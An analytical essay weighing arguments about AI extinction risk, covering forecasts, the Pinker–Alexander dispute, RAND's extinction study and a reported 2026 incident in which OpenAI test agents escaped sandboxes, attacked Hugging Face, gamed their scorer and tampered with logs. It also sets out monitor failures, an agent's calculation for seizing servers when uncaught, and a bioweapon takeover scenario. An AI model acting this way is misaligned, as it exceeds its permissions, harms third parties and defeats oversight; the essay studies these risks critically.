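Marcus concedes more to Coxon than his essay's title suggests. He defends Coxon against people who lied about his career, and he presumes superintelligence will arrive eventually. He also finds it terrifying that people at these companies believe the technology is dangerous and have found reasons to keep building it.

Marcus disagrees with Coxon about what would happen next. Even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and somehow could not be unplugged, he says, people who predict extinction would still have to explain how this leads to the death of every human being. He has never seen any of them do so with any sophistication. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but finds its extinction story weak. He complains that advocates imagine a war between humans and machines but seem to know nothing about how wars work.

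Hinton's answer on Newsnight shows what Marcus means. When Derbyshire pressed him, Hinton said AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Any of these could be terrible and still leave a great many survivors.

Hinton could reply that we don't need to know the method, because a beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which move will do it. This comparison gives some reason to expect that a superintelligence could beat us at many things, but much less reason to expect that nobody would survive. Chess players start with equal pieces, and the rules define what counts as losing. Humans start with control of the power stations, factories and armies, and there are billions of us spread over the whole planet.

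Marcus also charges that a decade of such talk has made the AI companies richer and more powerful. Every time advocates scream, he writes, investors "toss in billions more". He puts the advocates' own funding at perhaps a billion dollars and says their safety work has not solved the core problem. His claim about investors needs more support than he gives it, because the companies' products improved over the same decade, which could also explain the investment.

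### What a 10 per cent chance means

Ball says Hubinger's number "seems plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". Whether he is right depends on how we define probability.

On the frequency view, a probability is the proportion of times something happens in a long run of similar trials. A fair die lands on six about one time in six, which anyone can check by rolling it. We have no long run of civilisations that built superintelligence, so on this view Hubinger's 10 per cent has no meaning. The same is true of a forecast that a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning next year's election.

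On the other view, a probability is somebody's degree of belief, measured for example by the odds at which they would accept a bet. It can apply to an event that happens only once. A person's beliefs still have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance by 2036 has to give survival 90 per cent, and can't give extinction 12 per cent by 2031. But one person could consistently say 0.1 per cent and another 60, so we can't decide whom to believe by checking for consistency alone.

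Ball is therefore wrong if he means that nobody may assign a probability to a one-off event, but he is right that a number given without reasons shows little more than what Hubinger believes.

Hinton has come close to agreeing. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's figure had no basis in science or research. Hinton answered in October that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his Guardian interview. He said you wouldn't get in a car if you were told it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over. That comparison works because we know how often cars roll over, and we have no such record for AI extinction. Hinton can't use the number as a figure of speech and also expect legislators to treat it as a measurement, as Sanders did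 a month later.

It also matters which period a forecast covers. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years means a yearly chance of

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105, or about 1 per cent.

The same conversion shows how far apart some well-known estimates are.

| Estimate | As stated | Equal yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: AI kills all humans | more than 10% in 10 years | more than 1.05% |
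| Hinton, October 2026: AI causes human extinction | 10–20% in the coming decades (30 years assumed here) | 0.35–0.74% |
| Carlsmith, 2022: existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | more than 10% by 2070 | more than 0.22% |
| Ord: existential catastrophe from any cause | 1 in 6 over a century | 0.18% |

Carlsmith and Hubinger both say "more than 10 per cent", but they cover different periods. Averaged per year, Hubinger's minimum is nearly five times Carlsmith's and nearly six times Ord's figure, which covers every cause and includes catastrophes that leave survivors. Hubinger may have good reasons for a higher estimate, since he was writing several years later, when AI could do much more. But people who quote these numbers as if they confirmed one another overlook a large disagreement.

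The yearly figure is an average, and Hubinger's view implies that the risk is uneven. If there were no risk for the first three years, the risk in each of the remaining seven would have to be about 1.5 per cent to reach the same total.

Waiting to see what happens won't settle which forecast is right. Imagine a reader who thinks Hubinger's 10 per cent and a sceptic's 0.1 per cent are equally likely to be right, and that everybody is still alive ten years later. Hubinger gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9, so the reader's confidence in Hubinger should fall only from 50 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47. If everybody died, nobody would be left to check the forecasts. Michael Vermeer of RAND, quoted by Hiltzik, makes a related point, calling such forecasts prophecies because they depend on untestable assumptions.

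Hubinger could still make his estimate much more useful by showing how he built it. With invented numbers, he might see a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within the decade, a 50 per cent chance that it would then be misaligned, and a 40 per cent chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. These multiply to 10 per cent. Someone with Marcus's doubts could accept the first two figures but put the last at 1 per cent, which makes the total 0.25 per cent, and the two of them would then know to argue about the last figure.

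He could also say how his estimate would change if governments acted. A ban on superintelligence that lowered the risk from 10 per cent to 9 would be much harder to justify than one that lowered it to 1, and the case for Sanders's bill depends on that difference. He could also publish forecasts about the near future, such as whether another company's agents will break out of a test in the next year. If he gave 50 such events a 10 per cent chance each, about five should happen. A good record on those questions wouldn't prove him right about extinction, but it would give readers some reason to take his confidence seriously.

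### Who was to blame for the Hugging Face break-in

Ball's complaint about "gone rogue" concerns the episode Coxon had raised with CNN. In July 2026 OpenAI was using 898 puzzles to test how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased model that supplied about 95 per cent of the agents involved, according to Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure what they could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate the test from the outside world. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they looked for help with the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

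Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist whose criticism of surveys Becker uses, wrote that "the blame lies with the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions". OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. Newport argued similarly in July, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, that such a test requires a model to get round restrictions and break into servers. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, goes further in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*. She thinks talk of rogue machines helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its models sound extremely powerful.

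The fullest account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out at the end of August. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorised shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

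This goes beyond what Newport described. OpenAI had asked for hacking, but not for hundreds of agents to combine against another company or interfere with records of what they had done. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" is a fair word if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, and not that the model had developed malicious goals. On that definition the agents went rogue. Mitchell is still right about who was to blame, but human fault doesn't rule out that the agents are dangerous.

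In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom describes correspondents, including an academic computer scientist, who insisted that OpenAI had faked the incident for publicity. That was already hard to believe in July, because Hugging Face had reported the attack first, and an outside investigation has since made it harder to believe.

Ball's point about language is partly right. He quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who noticed that METR's report describes the agents in roles such as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but never describes the corporation as the party in charge, with its own norms and ethics. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson (2026) similarly objects to calling the agents a civilisation, because the word draws attention away from OpenAI's inadequate safeguards.

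But the investigation's terms may explain this gap better than its vocabulary does. *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI set those terms and confined the inquiry largely to the week of the attack. Because the researchers were there to study the agents' behaviour, they had less chance to examine what the managers did. The headline also shows that a writer can call the bots "rogue" and still hold the company responsible. Kokotajlo, an AI-risk advocate, complains in the article that a corner store needs more paperwork to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI needs to run a swarm of agents.

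### An off switch that nobody thinks to use

Ball, drawing on Mitchell, says the AI was never out of control, because the operators could have switched it off at any time "had they been paying attention". But they weren't, and an off switch prevents harm only if it works and somebody notices the problem in time and decides to use it. If staff had a 30 per cent chance of noticing in time and a 90 per cent chance of then acting, even a perfect switch would prevent only 27 per cent of such incidents.

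OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. According to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The way the attack ended is worse for Ball's argument, because OpenAI probably switched off many of the agents by luck. Hugging Face overcame the attack only because a large number of the agents ceased to exist. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators couldn't establish why, but thought OpenAI had probably shut down the agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing.

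Companies could have AI systems watch the agents, since people can't read 70,000 messages as they arrive. METR tried something like this during its investigation, using models similar to the ones that had carried out the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, its chief scientist, found that the agents' reasoning often swayed the models doing the review, and called the resulting analysis "very credulous". Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants a law that forces companies to report such incidents, and has asked to co-sponsor an AI Kill Switch Act. These proposals respond to something that has already happened, so Stilgoe's objection to building regulation around "a future fantasy" doesn't apply to them. But a law that requires a kill switch will achieve little unless it also requires someone to monitor the agents.

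Mitchell's remedy, better security, would probably have prevented this break-in. The agents got out through a flaw that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about, so fixing every known flaw would not have been enough, but a test with no outside connection would have kept them in. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gold (2026, *What went wrong*) that companies might have to send engineers to a data centre to run risky tests instead of using the cloud.

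Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Commercial use is another reason for doubt. A company can disconnect an agent during a test, but customers buy agents to send emails, book flights and write software on machines that are online. Once an agent is working for a customer, its developer has to rely partly on it not trying to break into other people's computers. Hinton said on Newsnight that we have to design AI "so that it won't want to" get rid of us, and Hubinger writes in his post that Anthropic does not yet know how to do this for a superintelligence.

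## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander on superintelligence

Steven Pinker, a Harvard cognitive psychologist and popular science author, thinks that people who expect AI to want to get rid of humans confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He has doubted such scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged him to defend his position in a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which also set out his arguments, and Alexander replied with his own open letter.

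Alexander helped write AI 2027, the scenario that 80,000 Hours made into a film. In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) says that Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) picks out that phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it. Alexander is therefore a more moderate opponent than Soares, who wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

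### Why there was no debate

Alexander issued his challenge on X on 20 September, telling Pinker that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". In a second post he accused Pinker of making or sharing personal attacks, including claims that people fear AI because they are male, that nobody should trust them because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room.

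Pinker compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He thinks formal debates are a spectator sport that reduces a complicated question to two sides and rewards put-downs, with an audience vote that depends on who turns up. His side won the only one he had taken part in, but observers did not find it edifying. Alexander had wanted a bet on the result, and Pinker asked whether bets shouldn't be about verifiable predictions. He apologised for any offence, said he admired Alexander immensely, and denied ever having called him names.

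Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he hadn't proposed one for that purpose. He considered Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and wanted to read it back to him on stage, asking "Really? Really?" after every sentence.

Pinker and Alexander could both be right, because Pinker was denying that he had attacked Alexander, while Alexander was complaining on behalf of everyone who shares his worries. Pinker also said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and by that standard he was entitled to call most of the doom scenarios preposterous. But that standard is harder to reconcile with a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), where he wrote that people who discuss existential risk from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist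 movements. It was fair to criticize the habit, by which he meant piling one dubious assumption on another, but these people's membership, sex and lifestyles are irrelevant to whether they are right.

Alexander used to be less bothered by Pinker's remarks on AI. A page of quotations called *Steven Pinker* includes his 2019 advice that readers who had lost respect for Pinker over those remarks should treat him as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" and judge each idea separately.

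### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker says that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He argues instead that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world is limited because some facts can be learned only by observation and experiment.

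Alexander answers that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects GPT-9 to be more intelligent than GPT-6. If this continues, AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans. He compares Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because size is not a single quantity. A snake may be long but only a few inches tall, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing inside, but we can still say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

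The joke is a good reply to anyone who says that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. But a cruise ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than a person, whereas current AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, as Alexander accepts. He expects the weak skills to pass human level eventually too, but that follows only if they all keep improving. If human ability is scored at 100, a skill that starts at 70 and gains 10 points with each generation of AI reaches human level in three generations. One that starts at 60 and gains 2 points takes twenty, and one that gains nothing never reaches it. Pinker's best reply would therefore be to name a skill that has stopped improving and that an AI would need for a takeover.

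The need for experiments, which he mentions, should slow an AI that designs viruses much more than one that attacks computers. Nobody can work out by thought alone exactly how a new virus will spread, and a laboratory test can take weeks. In computing, an agent can try something and see the result within seconds. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took only four hours to find a general way to cheat on their test. An AI could also be dangerous without knowing everything, since it would only have to know more than the people trying to stop it.

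Alexander's sequence of model names is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. OpenAI chooses the names and is unlikely to call a model GPT-7 if it is worse than GPT-6, so the numbers would go up even if progress had nearly stopped. We learn more from how long each step takes and how large it is. An outside measure such as Epoch's index of AI capability, which Alexander also cites, is more useful for judging that.

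### What the 80 per cent figure shows

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called g, the general factor behind IQ scores. Pinker accepts that g exists and is useful for comparing people. Alexander argues that something like it exists in other minds, and cites studies that found a general factor in rats, in primates and across animal species. For AI he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems. The benchmarks ranged from grammar and trivia to software engineering.

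A simplified example shows how strong that pattern is. Imagine ten benchmarks, and suppose that the correlation between any two of them is the same number, r. The share of the total variation that a single factor can explain is then

(1 + 9r) ÷ 10.

For this to equal 0.8, r must be about 0.78. With a correlation that high, a model that beats its rivals at trivia will usually beat them at programming too. The other 20 per cent of the variation leaves room for exceptions. On a typical benchmark, a model's score would differ from the factor's prediction by about √0.2, or 0.45, of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread. Alexander says the factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation "on any benchmark", but a figure like this normally describes all the benchmarks together, and the factor may explain much less of the variation on some of them.

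Pinker had already rejected the comparison with IQ in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, quotes him as saying that g is "completely irrelevant to AI". He pointed out that g measures differences among humans, who all fall within a narrow range, and compared it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Better swimmers may also be better fencers, but that doesn't explain how bodies work, and nobody can build a superathlete by extrapolating the score.

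The benchmark study weakens part of this answer, because it found the pattern in AI systems. AI also improves differently from the athletes in Pinker's example. A pentathlete has to practise fencing and swimming separately, but training a larger model on more data improves many skills at once. Alexander suspects that a model's intelligence depends on its size and training data much as an animal's depends on its number of neurons, though he calls this speculative. Pinker is still right that a correlation is not a mechanism. The factor summarises differences among the models tested, and it doesn't show where human level lies or where progress will stop.

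The 80 per cent figure is even less informative about danger. A benchmark score measures how well a model does a task, and a model could score highly on every test in the study and still do only what its users asked. Researchers have to run different experiments to find out whether a model would resist being switched off or try to gain power.

The finding does matter to safety indirectly. Alexander says that models with better ordinary skills are also better at understanding their own situation and completing long tasks, often without specific training. If hacking ability also rises with ordinary skills, a developer will struggle to make a model much better at programming without making it much better at hacking. That supports the first step of Carlsmith's argument, which concerns what AI systems will be able to do. The fourth step, in which deployed systems seek power, needs separate evidence.

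### The critics' predictions

Alexander's strongest complaint is about Pinker's record. Alexander says Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was.

In June 2022, Pinker and Alexander took part in a long email discussion about GPT-3. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were generally more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Pinker and Aaronson debated again in July. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022), a sympathetic post on the blog New Savanna, traces Pinker's attitude to his research on how the mind computes verb forms. Years of detailed work on one small mechanism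 gave him good reason to be impatient with talk of intelligence in general.

One of the blunders Marcus had noticed was that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI still couldn't work out that a person who was alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

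Michio Kaku, a theoretical physicist and television presenter, made a similar judgement that year when he called chatbots glorified tape recorders. His comparison implies that a chatbot can't produce anything new.

Solving the trophy problem is only weak evidence against these critics, because AI companies read criticism and a famous mistake can end up in the next model's training data. A better test is the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. AI systems have reached its gold-medal standard, which is hard to reconcile with Kaku's comparison to a tape recorder, even if the systems learned their methods from human proofs, as students do.

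Alexander goes further and says that an internal OpenAI model "recently solved Navier-Stokes". The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling whether their solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. But as of the latest reports, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof, so Alexander should have described the result as a claim.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model in October. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Even when the computer accepts a proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. They can do that, and the results that hold up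 will be much better evidence than a company's announcement.

Whether Pinker was wrong to doubt exponential improvement depends on how improvement is measured. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of task that agents can handle had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it grows 64-fold in three and a half years. Epoch's index shows a steadier climb, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 12 points a year. Pinker could cite Epoch's index to defend his doubt, but he would have more trouble defending the general impression he gave that AI's blunders at the time showed how limited the technology was.

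Pinker no longer defends all of his earlier position. In his letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release their products, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report on the letter. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release them came from the community that had long warned about the risks.

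The second admission matters more for the argument about danger. Pinker's confidence had depended partly on people using a powerful tool sensibly, and Carlsmith's takeover scenario depends on their failing to. Companies have rushed out chatbots, and they will probably feel the same pressure with more capable systems.

### From capability forecasts to extinction forecasts

A critic who was wrong about what AI can do isn't necessarily as wrong about extinction. Suppose that in 2022 someone saw a 40 per cent chance of superintelligence arriving this century, a 10 per cent chance that it would then try to take control, and a 10 per cent chance that such an attempt would kill everyone. Multiplying these gives a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction. If progress since then persuades her to raise the first figure to 90 per cent, the result is 0.9 per cent, which is still small. Even if she became certain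 that superintelligence was coming, it would be only 1 per cent.

She should also change the other figures if they rested on the same mistake. If she thought an AI couldn't take control because a program that fails at counting trophies will never carry out a long plan, she no longer has that reason. Repeated errors in one direction are also a reason to be less confident in general, and Alexander says Pinker has made the same error at least three times.

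Alexander's better record is a reason to listen to him about what the next models will be able to do, but none of his forecasts about extinction can be checked yet. Some of AI 2027 can be checked soon. Pinker points out that 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published the scenario in April 2025, although their median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 ends without a superintelligence, that will count against their timing, but it will be little evidence about whether a later one would be safe.

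### Power without a wish to dominate

The other main dispute is about goals. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make paperclips that turns everything, including human bodies, into raw material. Pinker calls this preposterous. According to IT之家, he thinks it confuses intelligence with a desire for dominance and assumes a system that pursues one goal and ignores everything else. In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination".

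Intelligence is different from the desire for dominance. Humans have both partly because our ancestors competed with one another for food, mates and status. A language model has no such ancestors, but it learns from text written by people who do.

Readers who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* thought Pinker had missed the point by overlooking instrumental convergence, the argument that power helps with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more money and computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. AI-risk advocates conclude that a machine could kill us without malice, as Singal describes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. AI 2027 has such an ending, in which the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then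 kills the remaining humans because they are in the way.

A small calculation shows how this could work. An agent has a task to finish, and it values success at 1 and failure at 0. If it uses only the computers it is allowed to use, it has a 60 per cent chance of success. By taking over some other servers it could raise that to 90 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that someone would catch it first and shut it down. Its options are worth:

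- 0.6 if it stays within its limits
- 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it takes the servers.

The agent takes the servers, although nothing in these figures represents a desire for power.

Now suppose that the developers have also trained the agent to dislike breaking rules, which reduces the value of doing so by 0.2. Taking the servers is then worth only 0.52, and the agent stays within its limits. This illustrates Thorstad's objection, since the agent now cares about something besides its task. But the same training would fail if a more capable version of the agent could be sure of never getting caught. Taking the servers would then be worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the agent would break the rules again.

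This example also answers part of Pinker's complaint about single-minded machines, since the agent has two concerns and still misbehaves when one outweighs the other. Pinker could rightly reply that developers could make the penalty larger, but Hubinger says Anthropic has not solved the problem of doing so reliably for a superintelligence. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

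The July break-in is the best real example so far. OpenAI's agents were trying to do well on a test, and that was enough to lead hundreds of them to break into another company's computers. So a system can do harm without aiming to dominate. The agents' behaviour doesn't show that a similar system would try to take over the world, because breaking into a website for help with a test requires far less ability, and far less disregard for people, than killing everyone to make room for solar panels.

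Some critics object to saying that machines want anything. Yudkowsky and Soares ask in their book whether Stockfish, a powerful chess program, "wants" to win, and say the answer is "between you and your dictionary". *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay in The Hinternet, replies that we can't predict what an AI will do without knowing whether it really wants things, and that much of the book's argument makes sense only if machines become conscious.

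The chess engine Stockfish shows what is right and wrong in both positions. We can predict that it will protect its king without deciding whether it has desires. We can also predict that it will never try to bribe the referee, because it considers only moves on the board. We therefore need to know how widely an AI will search for ways to reach its goal. OpenAI's agents searched far outside the task they were given. Researchers can test how widely a model searches by giving it a task along with a forbidden shortcut, without first settling whether it is conscious.

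### The dangers Pinker accepts

According to IT之家, Pinker takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and agents without proper constraints. He says that doom scenarios do nothing to reduce these risks, and he recommends careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control. In June, Alexander had called for better safety research and international agreements to slow AI development. These proposals are quite compatible, since careful engineering takes time and companies in a race have little of it.

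But the disagreement over goals affects what engineers have to do. A bridge doesn't hide its cracks from inspectors, but some of the agents in the July break-in tried to tamper with logs, and Anthropic admits that its models may notice when researchers are testing them. An engineer who takes Pinker's third risk seriously has to plan for a system that works against inspection, whether or not it has any wish to dominate. Pinker needs some of the ideas he mocks to address that risk.

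The final scene of AI 2027, which he quotes at the start of his second reply, is a better target. In mid-2030 the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have silently infected almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Alexander and his co-authors had evidently considered Marcus's point that a catastrophe is likely to leave somebody alive. Their solution works only because the AI already has factories all over the world and nobody left can stop its drones. An AI without those advantages would have to kill everyone with the biological weapons alone.

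## The RAND study of nuclear war, pandemics and extinction

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its cold-war work on preventing nuclear catastrophe, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, three people at RAND asked whether nuclear war, biological weapons or deliberate heating of the planet could kill everyone on its own. Researchers can study that question without first settling what a superintelligence would want.

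### A sceptical hypothesis

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the study and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. As he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. For each of the three dangers, they worked out what an AI would have to do to kill every human being. They didn't consider whether an AI would want to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

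The team could have refuted the hypothesis with one good scenario, but no number of failed scenarios could have confirmed it, since an AI might use a fourth method that the team hadn't considered. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a merely plausible scenario doesn't refute it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, calls the study a war game, but Vermeer describes an analysis on paper.

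The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep running once the people who maintain it are dead.

Soares would dispute the first. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN story from September 2026, he repeats the argument that a machine could kill us by pursuing some other goal. Humans have wiped out many species that way, but the RAND study considered particular weapons, and it is hard to see how anything could find and destroy the last surviving villages by accident.

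### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

Nine countries together own just over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer thinks even an AI able to launch all of them would probably leave survivors. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Even if an AI aimed at the places that would burn best, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the mammals that outlived the dinosaurs were mostly small and needed little food.

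If the RAND study is right, a nuclear war would be a catastrophe on a scale nobody has seen, but it probably wouldn't end the species, whoever or whatever started it. The CNN reporters, however, wrote that nuclear weapons are "generally understood to be capable of killing off all human life". A Lancet study from October 2026 also named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as unlikely but possible extinction threats this century, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

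The RAND researchers considered three ways in which AI could lead to a nuclear launch. A government could make AI part of its decision-making, an AI could deceive the decision-makers, or it could gain control without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), the researchers judged that strict safeguards prevent all three "at present", but that this could change if AI entered the chain of decisions. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Her example shows that such a barrier makes an attack harder, but that one person with a USB drive can defeat it.

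RAND's authors took pathogens more seriously. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If a disease reaches a share *a* of the world's 8.3 billion people and kills a share *d* of those it reaches, the number of survivors is

8.3 billion × (1 − *a* × *d*).

| Share of people reached | Share of those who die | Survivors |
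|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 83 million |
| 99.9% | 100% | 8.3 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.99994% | 100% | about 5,000 |

Vermeer's team thought that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they infected. Infecting everyone would be harder, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an attacker would have to find and kill them some other way. The team expected that by then the infrastructure AI now depends on would "almost certainly shut down" for lack of people to run it.

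The RAND researchers still couldn't rule the scenario out. That is a weak statement, and *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, makes it about human extinction in general, but the researchers gave reasons for it. An attacker could combine methods, so that a less lethal disease would be enough if nuclear weapons then struck the survivors. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and they would have to find one another. If five thousand people were scattered evenly over the world's land, each would have an area the size of Belgium, although people on a remote island would at least be together.

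Deliberate climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Vermeer doesn't think ordinary warming would kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for centuries. He estimates that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic humans produce each year would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Vermeer and his co-authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

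Someone would have to produce chemicals on that scale, hide the production from international monitors and want to kill everyone. The authors found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect", so humans might not need AI to carry out the report's most convincing extinction scenario.

### How critics and advocates use the report

Hiltzik relied on Vermeer's work in his Los Angeles Times column dismissing the extinction warnings. He wrote that the team had acknowledged that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but "thought they probably should be". The study's conclusions on pathogens and climate don't support the second claim. Hiltzik also stressed that all three threats require human action. At present they do, but the third capability on RAND's list is persuading or deceiving people, and the need for human action offers little protection if, for example, a chemist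 doesn't know what he is helping to make. Vermeer wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about such dangers, replied in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argued that a future AI had no reason to limit itself to three methods, and that Vermeer's team had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves. It also thought the team had the order of events wrong, because conquerors seldom begin by killing everyone. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had taken control in this way could kill the rest of us later by any means, without needing to act quickly.

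The Dutch example is a good argument against the view that an AI would have to kill billions of people before it could rule, but it doesn't show how software could bring about such a surrender. Germany had an army on Dutch soil, and Dutch officials kept much of the country running under the occupation. An AI would need a substitute for both. The Observatory suggests that it could hire people with stolen money or manipulate what they believe, but admits that this is speculative.

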